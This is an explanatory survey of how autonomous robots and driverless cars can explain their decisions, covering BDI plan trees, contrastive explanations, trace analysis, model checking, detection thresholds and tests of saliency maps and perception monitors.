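Failed conditions and preferences need slightly different treatment. The agent's path to X splits from the path to F at the closest node above both, so the procedure keeps the factors from that choice and any choice below it, and discards those from higher up. At an "sone" node, it also ignores options that came before the foil in the order.

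If someone asks why the agent got its own card instead of a colleague's, the explanation includes only two of the six factors: the agent had its own card and preferred to use it.

People often ask just "why did you do X?" without naming a foil. A valid foil F is an action that the agent could have taken in place of X but did not. The procedure then looks for every valid foil and includes a factor if it would appear in the answer for any of them. To avoid searching through every possible course of events, Winikoff checks whether X and F lie under the same OR node and whether each could be the first action of its branch.

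### The rover's detour

The rover from the first section, which heads for Waypoint B, comes to believe that something is in the way and goes to Waypoint C, is a convenient case for trying the procedure by hand. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell did not publish a goal-plan tree for it, so the following one is an illustration:

- Choose a task (one)
  - Patrol, if a patrol is due (seq)
    1. Measure radiation at A. Precondition: the sensor works.
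    2. Move on (sone)
       1. Drive to B, if the route to B is clear. Precondition: the battery is charged.
       2. Drive to C, if the route to C is clear. Precondition: the battery is charged.
    3. Measure radiation at the new waypoint. Precondition: the sensor works.
  - Leave the store, if the radiation is dangerous
  - Wait

The order under "Move on" expresses the rover's preference for B. The rover measures the radiation at A, believes that the route to B is blocked, and drives to C. The full answer to "why did you drive to C?" has eight factors, and the answer to "why did you drive to C instead of B?" has three.

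| Factor | Where the procedure finds it | In the contrastive answer? |
|---|---|---|
| I want to patrol the store | Goal above the action | No |
| A patrol is due | Condition on that goal | No |
| My sensor works | Precondition of the earlier reading at A | No |
| The radiation is not dangerous | Failed condition of leaving the store | No |
| I prefer patrolling to waiting | Open option that the rover did not take | No |
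| My battery is charged | Precondition of driving to C | Yes |
| The route to C is clear | Condition on driving to C | Yes |
| The route to B is not clear | Failed condition of the option that came first | Yes |

The patrol lies above both actions, so the explanation omits everything about the choice of task. An operator who asks only "why did you drive to C?" could receive the same short answer, because driving to B is the only valid foil. Leaving the store is not a valid foil because it would have replaced the whole patrol, including the reading at A.

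The short answer still contains one irrelevant item, the charged battery. The rover needed it to reach either waypoint, so it cannot explain why the rover chose C. Winikoff's filter keeps all the preconditions of X without checking whether F shares them. A designer could add that check, which would reduce the answer to "the route to B is blocked and the route to C is clear".

Luckcuck and colleagues want their rover to cite the rule against collisions, but the tree includes this rule only as the condition that a route be clear. A programmer would have to store the rule itself next to the condition for the answer to include it. The answer also can't show whether the obstacle was real.

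### How much shorter the answers become

Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees to measure how much the filter usually removes, since a few hand-picked examples cannot show this. Each tree had at least 20 nodes and up to five levels, with between two and five children for each goal. He based these settings on a published 22-node tree for a robot that makes pancakes. For every action in every tree, a program produced a trace that included the action and marked conditions as true or false to match it. The program then counted the factors in the full answer and in the contrastive answer for each valid foil.

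Winikoff reports the results as graphs and gives no single average. When the full answer is short, the filter can't shorten it much. Once the full answer has more than 10 factors, the median contrastive answer stays roughly the same length while the full one keeps growing. This makes sense because the filter discards nearly everything above the point where X and F diverge, and a larger tree adds more factors above that point than below it. Contrastive answers were also substantially shorter than full ones for two ready-made trees from a programming competition, one for controlling lifts and one for logistics.

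The result is convincing as a count of factors in trees of this kind, but real programs may benefit less. Winikoff's generator gives each node its own condition, whereas in a real library the same belief, such as "the battery is charged", may appear in a dozen conditions. The full answer would list that belief only once, so it would be shorter to begin with. The test also uses every valid foil, including ones that no person would think of. Winikoff also tested the answers on people, with mixed results.

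### Tracing back through stored events

Another way to find reasons is to follow the trace backwards. Koeman and colleagues built a prototype that does this for Gwendolen. Its trace records when the agent creates or selects an intention, when a plan's condition proves true, which plan the agent selects, and every action and change of belief. To limit overhead, they store the key events instead of the agent's complete state at every step. Koeman's earlier work found that a programmer can reconstruct the whole run from such changes without a significant loss of speed.

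Each type of event has its own rule for finding what led to it. The agent took an action because it had selected a plan that contained that action. It selected the plan because an event triggered the plan and the plan's condition held. It held a belief because perception supplied it, a plan added it, or the programmer put it there at the start. For the nuclear rover at waypoint 4, these rules trace driving to the entrance back to the plan for dangerous radiation, then to the belief "danger: orange", and then to perception, where the trace ends.

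When several earlier events could explain the same thing, the software picks the most recent one. But if a robot alternates between two intentions, such as inspecting a pipe and watching its battery, the event just before a turn may belong to the wrong one. Each intention therefore has an identification number, and the software searches only among events with the same number.

A complete chain of reasons would go back to the start of the program. The prototype stops after giving the reason the agent selected a plan or created an intention, and the user can click on a belief to ask for the next link. It also omits the success of the plan's previous steps, which an earlier tool for programmers included as a reason. Koeman and colleagues judged that most users would not count this as part of an explanation.

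The selection matters because the raw trace is very verbose. In one example, seven entries record little more than a robot adopting the goal of holding some rubble. The entries also contain program terms, so a programmer has to write a dictionary to translate them. For an aircraft that inspects oil rigs, the dictionary turns "enactRoute(route2, t2)" into "enact route2 with target t2", which is still not quite ordinary English.

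A large language model could phrase the result better, but it also needs the trace. According to *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025), which collects users' questions for household robots, a language model without access to the relevant logs may produce plausible text unrelated to what happened.

The evidence for the prototype is thin. The developers of the oil-rig program looked at sample explanations and thought that their users, who are experts in flying unmanned aircraft, would find them useful. Koeman and colleagues had not yet formally evaluated the prototype, and they left "why not?" questions for later. Winikoff's method handles such questions better because its tree contains the rejected options, but the trace shows more clearly where a belief came from. A robot could use both methods, since they work on the same plans.

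Both methods produce an explanation only in response to a question. Wang and colleagues wrote an algorithm that decides when a robot should explain itself without being asked. In their example, a user tells a kitchen robot to put the used cups in the dishwasher, and the robot drives past the cups to the dishwasher. For each action, the robot stores the set of actions that the user would expect next. If its next action is not in the set, the robot gives an explanation and adds the action to the set, so that it won't explain the same sequence again.

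A second algorithm composes the explanation. It gathers the conditions on the chain of plans behind the surprising action, then finds the first upcoming step that will change one of those conditions. The robot can then say that the dishwasher door is closed and that it is going to open the door. The prototype is written in Jason, a BDI language, and runs in simulation. Its record of what users expect is crude, so a visitor who arrives after the first explanation will not hear it. Wang and colleagues suggest keeping a separate record for each person.

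### "Why can't you do this?"

A trace records only what happened, so an inspector can't use it to find out, before the machine starts work, whether the machine would refuse a dangerous instruction. The architecture that Luckcuck and colleagues proposed in 2022 handles both this kind of question and questions about the past.

The central component described in the first section has two parts, a BDI agent and an explainer. The agent receives reports from the sensors, turns them into beliefs, selects plans and sends commands to the motors. The explainer stores the raw sensor data with the beliefs the agent formed from it, and each plan with its trigger. It can answer questions about the past from these records alone.

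When a user asks why the robot won't do something, the explainer starts what the paper calls a dry run. For example, an inspector might ask, "why can't you go to Waypoint X?", where X is very close to a drum of radioactive waste. The explainer passes the instruction to go there to the agent, which searches for a workable plan, finds none, and returns the reason. The explainer can then answer that the rover's map shows the waypoint closer to a drum than the rover is allowed to go. Engineers could ask the agent many such questions in simulation before they connect it to a robot.

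The idea has a precedent in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), which Luckcuck and colleagues cite for using a copy of the agent's reasoning to assess the consequences of actions in advance. But Luckcuck and colleagues offer only a design, and they acknowledge that an ordinary BDI agent would need modification. The explainer has to match the inspector's words to a plan and trigger the agent's reasoning on demand.

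A dry run would also have to check every condition of a plan, as the Gwendolen program for the other nuclear rover shows. Suppose the rover has measured 130 and is driving to the entrance, and an operator asks why it can't inspect waypoint 5. Two conditions of the inspection plan now fail, because the rover believes the radiation is dangerous and is also heading for the entrance. An explainer that stopped at the first failure might report only that the rover is heading for the entrance and leave out the radiation. The dry run must also end before the agent carries out any step of a plan, since the first steps of this one change a belief and start the motors.

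A more serious problem arises when the safety rule is in the navigation software, which handles distances in many robots. If the agent's plans do not include the minimum distance from a drum as a condition, the agent will find a suitable plan, and the dry run will wrongly indicate that the rover could go to Waypoint X. The method is therefore reliable only for rules that the agent checks or that the navigation software checks during the dry run.

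### Checking every decision with a model checker

A dry run tests one instruction against one set of beliefs, while a program called a model checker explores every possible run of a system and reports any that breaks a stated requirement. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) is a model checker for BDI agents. It checks the agent program that the robot will use, so engineers don't have to write a simplified model that might not match it.

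Engineers state the requirements in a logic with symbols for time and for the agent's beliefs, goals, intentions and actions. The symbol □ means "at all future moments", ◇ means "at some future moment" and B means "the agent believes". Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, explain what this allows by comparing two requirements:

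□ ¬bad

□ B ¬bad

Nobody can prove that nothing bad will ever happen when a robot acts in the real world, where a tyre may burst or a wall may collapse. A model checker can instead test whether the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening, by feeding it all combinations of reports that perception might send. If this requirement holds, the agent never deliberately chooses something it believes to be unsafe. Dennis and colleagues consider this the most important thing to establish about a decision-maker that replaces a human operator, and they applied the approach to search-and-rescue robots, satellites and cruise control.

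For the nuclear rover, one requirement is that after a successful visit to waypoint 4 with no belief in danger, the agent will eventually head for waypoint 5:

□ ((B going(4) ∧ B arrived ∧ ¬B danger ∧ ¬B going(0)) ⇒ ◇ B going(5))

Waypoint 0 is the entrance, "arrived" is short for the program's code for a successful move, and "danger" covers the orange and red warnings. The engineers had to write a separate formula for each waypoint because the logic cannot express "for every waypoint".

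A system can satisfy a requirement as written without doing what its author intended. The rover was supposed to inspect each waypoint it reached, so the engineers first checked that it would eventually perform the action "inspect". But that action does not name a waypoint, so the requirement for waypoint 4 would have held even if the rover had skipped waypoint 4 and inspected waypoint 5. The engineers noticed this and added a version that checks whether the agent believes it has inspected that particular waypoint. This version is better, though it relies on the program adding the belief only after a real inspection.

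The agent's beliefs may still not match the world. In 47 simulated drives, the rover's navigation software stopped on average about 21 centimetres from its target. The engineers had set a tolerance of 25 centimetres and concluded that the software met its requirement, but the worst drive ended 43 centimetres away. A model checker that examines only the agent would not reveal such an error, because it assumes that "arrived" is true.

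The checking is also slow. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) describes it as a significant bottleneck, because AJPF builds its model of the program by executing all possible paths. If perception can send 10 yes-or-no reports, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations at each step, and more than a billion sequences over three steps. Model checkers skip states they have already visited, but engineers still have to keep the number of reports small.

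Model checking complements explanation because both use the same plans. If a rover reports that it left because of dangerous radiation, an engineer can check whether believing the radiation is dangerous makes it leave in every possible run. A counterexample would show that the stated reason was incomplete. Luckcuck and colleagues also suggest translating the verified requirements into ordinary language so that people without training in logic can judge whether they are the right ones.

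### Rules, planners and behaviour trees

Other kinds of decision software are readable too. The simplest is a list of rules, like the braking rule in the first section, and the explanation for an action is which conditions held or failed. Rules don't include goals, so the explanation can't give the action's purpose unless a programmer adds it.

A planner is a program that works out a sequence of actions from a goal and a description of what each action requires and changes. It usually outputs only the plan, or a message that it found none. To answer "why A instead of B?", an engineer can force the planner to include B, run it again and compare the results. If the plan with B takes 75 seconds and the plan with A takes 60, the explanation is that the plan with A is 15 seconds faster. If no plan with B reaches the goal, the engineer can look for the requirement that rules B out.

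Some planning agents also explain events they did not predict. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) reviews a system called ARTUE, which predicts the state of the world after each step of its plan. When the actual state differs, ARTUE looks for a hidden fact that would explain the difference, and it may then adopt a new goal. This explanation is a hypothesis, so the system could be wrong about the hidden fact and still report accurately why it changed its goal.

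Behaviour trees are common in robotics and computer games. They have "sequence" nodes, which run their children in order until one fails, and "fallback" nodes, which try their children in order until one succeeds. These correspond closely to "seq" and "sone", so much of Winikoff's procedure could carry over. However, the software rechecks the tree many times a second and a branch may start and stop repeatedly, so an explanation has to identify when the behaviour really changed.

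Winikoff also mentions that the method can be applied to software that has no readable plans. Researchers build a graph of the system's observed behaviour and attribute beliefs and intentions to the system. The resulting explanations may predict the behaviour well, but the attributed intentions are part of the researchers' model, and the system may not have made its choice that way. These explanations therefore need the same testing as any other imitation.

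### Where written plans fall short

Somebody has to write the plans in advance for a particular mission and environment. For example, when the nuclear rover's navigation software reports that a move has failed, the matching plan only prints the word "Failure". If the rover met an obstacle it could not get round, it would stop and have no detour to explain. "I have no plan for this" would be an accurate answer and of some use to the programmer, but it would be little help to an operator whose robot has stopped in a radioactive store. Luckcuck and colleagues think their architecture should also work for agents that learn new plans, as long as the agent and the explainer can both read them. However, a learned plan may contain conditions that mean nothing to a person.

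Large plan libraries lead to long explanations. Winikoff's filter shortens them well when the user states the foil, the alternative they are comparing the action with. When the user doesn't, the procedure combines the answers for all the valid foils, so the explanation may still be long if the agent has 30 options at one node. Guessing a single foil would keep the answer short, but a wrong guess can remove the fact the user wanted.

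Dennis, Farrell and Fisher (2023), in *Developing Multi-Agent Systems with Degrees of Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, accept that symbolic agents will be too slow to avoid obstacles in an emergency. They suggest that a vehicle could contain both a fast neural component and a slower symbolic one, and use one or the other depending on the urgency of the situation. Their position paper gives no timings, and the claim about speed is probably too broad. A computer can check one braking rule in far less than a thousandth of a second, but a BDI agent that has to sort through hundreds of plans and many new beliefs may take much longer.

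With this division of work, the component that explains least makes the decisions that are hardest to explain. If the fast component swerves the car, the BDI agent can report that it handed over control and which belief made the situation urgent, but not why the car went left instead of right. An investigator would need a record of the handover and the fast component's inputs, and would then have to study that component by other means.

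## What can be explained about neural perception

If a car hits a pedestrian and gives the explanation "I kept going because I believed the road was clear", that explanation may be faithful to the car's reasoning even though the belief was false. A BDI agent's trace goes back only as far as the beliefs supplied by perception, so an investigator who wants to know why the belief was false has to examine the neural network and the software that turns the network's output into beliefs.

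### From network output to belief

A detector network receives an image and outputs a long list of candidates. Each candidate has a box around part of the image, a class such as "person" or "bicycle", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. In a typical system, five steps turn this list into beliefs:

1. **Merging.** The network usually produces many overlapping boxes for one person. A routine called non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score and discards the others.
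2. **Thresholding.** The software discards every remaining candidate whose score is not above a fixed value.
3. **Tracking.** A tracker matches the surviving boxes with those from earlier frames and estimates each object's speed and direction. Many trackers wait for several matches before they report a new object.
4. **Locating.** The software uses the camera's calibration, or radar and laser measurements, to convert a position in the image into metres from the car.
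5. **Translating.** A short program turns the track into a statement such as "pedestrian, 20 metres ahead".

*Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) writes the second step as

D(c) = {R ∈ D : p(R) > c}

where D is the set of boxes left after merging, p(R) is the confidence of box R, and c is the threshold. Everything outside D(c) disappears before the decision layer can use it. Mistakes can also enter at the tracking step, for example if the class of an object keeps changing from frame to frame, as it did before the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

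The belief "my lane is clear" is often not based on any detection. The software adds it when the list of objects in the lane is empty, so a missed pedestrian and an empty road produce the same belief.

In the earlier example, a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour. Suppose that the detector draws the right box and picks the right class, but its score is 0.45 and the threshold is 0.5. The software discards the candidate, so the tracker receives nothing, "my lane is clear" stays true, and the braking rule's condition fails. Six frames later, the pedestrian has moved out of a shadow and the score reaches 0.52. If the tracker needs three matching frames, it reports the pedestrian two frames after that. At 30 frames a second, this eight-frame delay lasts 0.27 seconds, and the car uses up 3.7 of the 8 metres it had to spare.

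A threshold of 0.4 would have prevented the delay, but it would also cause more false alarms. If one frame in 1,000 contains a false pedestrian with a score between 0.4 and 0.5, a camera that takes 108,000 frames an hour will produce 108 such frames in that time. The tracker would filter out some of these false detections, but braking hard for the rest would endanger the traffic behind the car.

To expose a case like this, the recorder has to store what happened on both sides of the threshold:

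- every candidate above a very low score, with its box, class and confidence;
- the reason the software discarded a candidate, such as overlap, a low score or too few matching frames;
- the thresholds and tracker settings in force at the time;
- the number, age and past classes of each track;
- each belief, with the track and camera frame behind it;
- for "my lane is clear", the sensors that were working and the area they covered.

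The candidates take up little space. If each of eight cameras produces 100 candidates per frame and each candidate needs 32 bytes, an hour of driving takes about 2.8 gigabytes, or roughly a thousandth of the raw video. An investigator with this record could see that the network had found the pedestrian and that the threshold removed the candidate. The investigator would then need to explain why the network gave the candidate a score of 0.45 and why the engineers set the threshold at 0.5. The design documents may explain the choice of threshold.

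Weak detections of real pedestrians are common, at least for a general-purpose detector. In *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, Florez-Zela (2026) ran the YOLOv8s detector on 6,000 labelled pedestrians from each of PIE and JAAD, two collections of video from moving cars. With the confidence threshold set to 0.001 to keep weak detections, the detector still produced no adequate box for 27 percent of the pedestrians in PIE and 21 percent in JAAD. A third of those it found scored below 0.284 in PIE and below 0.164 in JAAD, so a threshold of 0.5 would have removed at least a third of them. A carmaker's own detector should do better, because this one had no extra training on the two collections and some of the pedestrians were only 30 pixels tall.

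### Ways to examine the network

The record shows what score the network gave. Engineers have several methods for investigating the score itself, and each supports only certain conclusions.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What an investigator may conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | An image, the network and one of its outputs | A value for every pixel | Which regions probably influenced the output | Which property of a region mattered |
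| Sufficient pixel set | An image, its label and a network that will answer queries | A small set of pixels that keeps the label when a neutral colour covers the rest | These pixels are enough for the label | Whether the network relied on them in the full image |
| Changed-input test | The original image and an edited one | Two outputs to compare | This edit changes the output, or does not | Whether the edit introduced something unnatural |
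| Similar training examples | An image and the training set | The training images that the network represents most similarly | The training data may have a gap or wrong labels | Whether those images caused the error |
| Uncertainty or unfamiliarity measure | An image or the network's internal values | A warning score | The system had, or lacked, a warning sign | What caused the error |

### Heat maps and the tests that some of them fail

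The simplest heat map shows the gradient of the output. If S is the network's score and x is the image, the map is

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

which gives, for each pixel, how much the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM uses gradients at a late layer of the network and produces a coarser map. Guided Backpropagation discards negative contributions on the way back through the network, which gives sharper pictures.

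A sharp heat map can still mislead. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noticed that some heat maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without using any information from the network. They proposed two tests. One replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and checks whether the map changes. Randomising the weights removes what the network learned, so a map that stays the same cannot be explaining what the network learned. The other test compares maps from a network trained on correct labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels.

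Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed because their maps did not change however many layers the researchers randomised. Judging maps by eye can be misleading. The map from integrated gradients, another popular method, still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, although its positive and negative values no longer matched the original ones.

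Later experiments show that a method can also fail in part. *FedXCrop* (2026), a paper on recognising crop diseases, compared maps of only 40 images from before and after the researchers randomised the final classifier. It used rank correlation, where 1 means that two maps rank the pixels in the same order of importance and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.39 for Grad-CAM but 0.75 for SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image. SmoothGrad's map therefore came largely from the image and not from what the classifier had learned.

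*Playing the network backward* (2026) found a related problem in LIME and KernelSHAP, which divide an image into patches before testing it. On two of the networks in its 565-image test, the maps kept a structural similarity of about 0.86 after full randomisation, even though the pixel rankings changed greatly. Because the patch outlines come from the image, a viewer may recognise a pedestrian's shape in such a map whatever the network has learned.

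Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that some of the failures on these tests may come from the tasks that Adebayo and colleagues chose rather than from the methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a method can pass both tests and still be useless for the job at hand, so the tests are most useful for ruling methods out.

Most of this work concerns classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied the randomisation test to three detectors and scored the saliency maps out of 7 on visual criteria. Every method scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0, but on Faster R-CNN, integrated gradients scored 5 and Guided Backpropagation scored 1. They still concluded from other measurements that all the methods pass. The exact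 scores don't mean much because the test used 15 images and subjective scoring, but the differences between detectors are a good reason to repeat the test on the detector that was in the car.

#### An evaluation on pedestrians

Another kind of test removes the highlighted pixels and measures how quickly the detection collapses. Florez-Zela used it to compare two types of heat map on 300 detected pedestrians from each video collection. The first, D-RISE, covers random parts of the scene around the pedestrian, reruns the detector each time, and gives high values to pixels whose visibility goes with a strong response:

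S = (1/Np) Σ f(R ⊙ Mᵢ) Mᵢ

Here R is the part of the image around the pedestrian, Mᵢ is one of N = 2,000 random masks, p = 0.5 is the chance that a mask leaves a given cell visible, and f is the strength of the detection. The second method, EigenCAM, needs only one run and computes the map from the network's internal values.

For each map, a program blacked out pixels from most to least important and plotted the strength of the detection as they disappeared. A smaller area under this curve indicates a more faithful map. The area averaged 0.112 for D-RISE and 0.350 for EigenCAM, so D-RISE, the slower method, was much better on this measure.

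However, the measure is flawed because it also depends on the initial strength of the detection. A detection that starts at 0.2 can't produce as large an area as one that starts at 0.8, no matter how poor the map is. Florez-Zela found a correlation of 0.76 between the area and the initial strength. In PIE, the maps averaged 0.083 for the least confident third of detections and 0.200 for the most confident third. An auditor who overlooked this could wrongly conclude that explanations work best for the pedestrians that the system detects least confidently.

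When he compared only detections of similar strength, the D-RISE maps were still less faithful on PIE than on JAAD in three of five strength bands, by 0.034 to 0.048. He used the same detector on both datasets. A manufacturer that validates its heat maps on footage from one set of roads therefore needs to check them again on footage from other roads. The study covers one detector and two types of map, so the size of the difference may not carry over to other systems.

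According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), the result of a removal test also depends on choices such as the size of the removed pieces and what replaces them. For example, a black patch on a street may look like an object, or like nothing in the training data.

In the assumed case, the investigator could make a heat map only because the recorder had kept the candidate detection that scored 0.45. If the map shows that the pedestrian's legs raised the score and the shaded upper body did not, the shadow may have kept the score low, and the investigator can test this by brightening the image. When the network produces no candidate, a method like D-RISE has no detection to explain.

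### Smallest sufficient pixel sets

A heat map ranks pixels but doesn't show how many of them the network needs. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, define an explanation that does. For a network N and an image x, let x_E be the image with only the pixels in E visible and a neutral value, such as black, everywhere else. The set E is a sufficient explanation if

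N(x_E) = N(x)

and no smaller set inside E also keeps the label. An image with n pixels has 2ⁿ possible sets, far too many to test, so their tool, ReX, finds an approximate answer:

1. It divides the image into four rectangles at random and queries the network with different combinations of them visible.
2. It gives each rectangle a "responsibility" for the label. A rectangle that is enough by itself gets 1. If it needs one other rectangle, each gets ½.
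3. It divides the important rectangles again and repeats the test, until the pieces contain fewer than 10 pixels or further division stops helping.
4. It repeats the process from 20 random starting divisions and averages the results.
5. It reveals pixels in order of responsibility until the original label returns.

ReX doesn't need access to a network's internals, so it suits an investigator who can only run a manufacturer's software. Chockler and colleagues compared it with eight other tools on four sets of images. On everyday photographs and a common network called ResNet50, ReX's pixel sets covered 3.3 percent of the image on average, compared with 4.9 percent for Grad-CAM, 6.5 percent for LIME and 10.3 percent for RISE, the classifier version of D-RISE. The comparison somewhat favours ReX, because the other tools produce only rankings and the researchers had to use ReX's last step to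 extract pixel sets from them. ReX took about 6 seconds per image. On another type of network, a vision transformer, its sets averaged 17 percent of the image.

In *You Only Explain Once*, Kelly, Chockler and colleagues (2023) adapted ReX to object detectors, which find several objects in one image. Their version tests all the objects at once. For ten objects, it needed 271 queries to a YOLO detector, compared with 2,071 for the original method. In one picture of a whole person, it showed that a foot was enough for the label "person".

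That result is useful to an engineer, but it doesn't prove that the detector used the foot to find the person. An image often contains several sufficient sets, and ReX found four in a photograph of a starfish. The faster version also stops at the first set it finds, which may not be the smallest.

*I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) warns that confidence may also be very low when only the chosen pixels are visible. If the foot alone is still classified as "person" but with a score of 0.1, a car with a threshold of 0.5 would discard the detection. An investigator should therefore require the score from the chosen pixels alone to reach the car's threshold.

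A set of pixels that is sufficient for a label may also be unnecessary, because the network could reach the same label from other pixels. ReX can search for sets that are both sufficient and necessary. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) reports that these sets are generally larger and contain more information.

The method helps least when the system misses a pedestrian. A completely black image would probably also produce the output "no pedestrian", so the smallest sufficient set of pixels would be empty. That answer is correct by the definition but gives the investigator no information. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) applies the same definition to failures of the whole vehicle, using obstacles instead of pixels.

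### Changing the input

An investigator who suspects a particular cause can test it by editing the recorded frame and running the same network again. Suppose that the pedestrian who scored 0.45 was carrying a large bag. Removing the bag from the frame raises the score to 0.70, while brightening the shadow instead raises it only to 0.47. Without the bag, the network would have detected the pedestrian in this frame, but brightening the shadow alone would not have been enough. Showing that the network has a general problem with bags would require many more edits and frames.

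Researchers can test how an object affects a car's planned path by removing it from the camera image, but the edited image has to look natural. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to replace objects in 210 street scenes with plausible background. They reran Alpamayo 1, a model that plans a car's path from camera images, on each of about 3,000 edited images and measured how far its average planned path moved. In one scene, the object with the largest effect on the path was a tennis racket. Removing a red traffic light moved the path by 0.76 metres on average and removing a green one moved it by 0.23 metres, although their colour test worked on only 119 of 531 lights.

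The rankings were unstable. Alpamayo 1 uses random numbers to generate its paths, so Panda and colleagues ran the experiment three times. Fewer than 6 percent of objects kept the same rank by average path movement, and only 40 percent of the top-three objects stayed in the top three. Someone who ran the test once might blame the wrong object. The experiment may exaggerate the instability, because the model received only one still image, from the front camera. The paper is also unfinished, with a placeholder where the figure for buses should be.

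The test is cleaner when the planner receives a list of objects instead of an image, because the tester can delete an entry. In *Attention Is Not Relevance*, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) did this in more than 80,000 simulated scenes with PlanT 2.0, a neural planner whose input gives each object's class, position and heading. They counted an object as relevant if removing it changed the planned speed by more than 2 metres per second or moved the path by more than 1.5 metres on average. They set the limits this high because merely reordering the list changed PlanT's plan by at least that much in one case in a hundred.

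They then checked whether attention weights identified the same objects. These weights control how much information the network takes from each part of its input, and engineers often treat them as an explanation. None of the three ways of combining the weights found every relevant object, and settings that found more relevant objects also flagged more irrelevant ones. Attention worked well on straight single-lane roads but was less accurate on multi-lane roads and at intersections, where an investigator would need it more.

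Deleting one object at a time can also miss a cause. If two pedestrians are crossing and either alone would make the car stop, the car still stops when one is deleted, so both appear irrelevant. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) instead adds each object alone to an empty scene, which identifies both pedestrians. But this approach would overlook objects that matter only in combination, such as two parked vans that together leave too narrow a gap.

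### Similar examples and warning signs

A network converts each image into a list of internal values before it produces an output. A program can compare the list for the crash image with the lists for the training images and retrieve the closest matches. If the closest matches to the missed pedestrian are pictures of lamp posts, the network probably represented the person much as it represents a post. If the pedestrian was carrying a large bag and the training set contains hardly any people with large bags, the engineers know which pictures to collect. To show that the gap caused the miss, they would have to add such pictures, retrain the network and test it again.

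Software-written explanations of a vision model's errors can be wrong. *VISLIX* (2025), a system for finding groups of images that a vision model handles badly, also produces written reasons for individual errors. Its developers marked some of these reasons as obviously incorrect, including one that blamed a piece of food for a false detection of a dog in a picture of a teddy bear.

Measures of uncertainty warn that an output may be wrong. The most obvious measure is the confidence score, but a score of 0.45 means a 45 percent chance of being right only if engineers have calibrated the network so that about 45 percent of detections with that score are correct. Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, note that such scores are often poorly calibrated. An object that the network misses may have no score.

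One monitor is a small second network that reads an object detector's internal values at four layers and predicts whether the detector has missed anything in the frame. On BDD100K, a large collection of driving images, it failed to flag 3.1 percent of the frames in which the Faster R-CNN detector had missed an object, compared with 16.5 percent for a monitor that used only confidence scores. With a different detector and the smaller KITTI collection, the four-layer monitor did worse, failing to flag 21 percent, compared with 18 percent for the confidence-based monitor and 6 percent for one that read only the last layer.

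A monitor can also achieve a low miss rate by raising the alarm too often. On BDD100K with Faster R-CNN, the published scores imply that about three in ten of the new monitor's alarms were false. It gave a random frame with a miss a higher warning score than a random frame without one only 72 percent of the time. The monitor takes less than a thousandth of a second, so a car could run it while driving and record the result. An investigator would learn from this record that the car had a reason to slow down, but not which object the car had missed.

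### Does a symbolic layer solve the problem or move it?

People who favour symbolic decision layers generally accept that neural networks will continue to handle perception. In their 2023 position paper, Dennis and colleagues expect recognition in a driverless vehicle to remain a learned component. They want symbolic software to make the high-level decisions that a human driver used to make, because engineers can check those decisions against rules written for people, and the vehicle can explain them to the authorities or to a driver who is taking over. Sheth, Roy and Gaur (2023), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, add that explicit symbols let an auditor follow a decision from input to output. They regard heat maps and similar examples as developer tools and say ordinary users find them hard to understand.

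The case of the pedestrian who scored 0.45 partly supports this view. With a good record, an investigator can quickly establish that the fault was in perception and not in the braking rule. An end-to-end system may not allow the two to be separated.

The opposing view is that the dividing line locates the difficulty without reducing it. The braking rule is easy to explain because the hard part, classifying something as a pedestrian, has already happened in the network. This objection is strong for driving in city traffic, where a sensible rule applied to a false belief can be fatal. It is much weaker for a robot that refuses an order or changes its route because of a real obstacle, since its rules and goals explain the decision.

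A second objection is that reducing an image to a list of objects loses information. When an image of 6.2 million numbers becomes "pedestrian, 20 metres ahead", the description omits where the person was looking and that one foot had just left the kerb. A planner that worked from the image could use both to brake earlier. It is uncertain how much this loss reduces driving performance. PlanT 2.0 receives only lists of objects, a road map and a route, and Lusvarghi and Gozalvez describe its results on two simulated driving benchmarks as state of the art. But the simulator provides the true position of every object. The results suggest that a good list can be enough to drive by, but they don't show how good a list a system can produce from real cameras.

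PlanT also shows that a decision can be hard to explain even when the planner's input is readable. The planner is a neural network, and finding out which objects influenced its decisions took thousands of deletions. The readable list made those deletions easy, whereas Panda and colleagues had to repaint photographs. A readable interface is therefore useful even between two neural networks.

Designers can reduce the loss by passing more information through the interface. Perception could report "possible pedestrian" for scores between 0.2 and 0.5, and a rule could make the car slow down until the score rises or the candidate disappears. After slowing to 40 kilometres an hour, the car in the example would need about 8 metres to stop instead of 12. It could also give a fuller explanation, such as "I slowed down because there might have been a person ahead."

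Adding "possibly" as a third value complicates the decision layer and makes the vehicle slow down for shadows more often. If each of ten reports from perception can be "yes", "no" or "possibly", a model checker has to check 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations at each step, up from 1,024. Engineers could limit the third value to the reports for pedestrians and cyclists, which would reduce the number to 2,304.

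## Driving models that state their reasons in words

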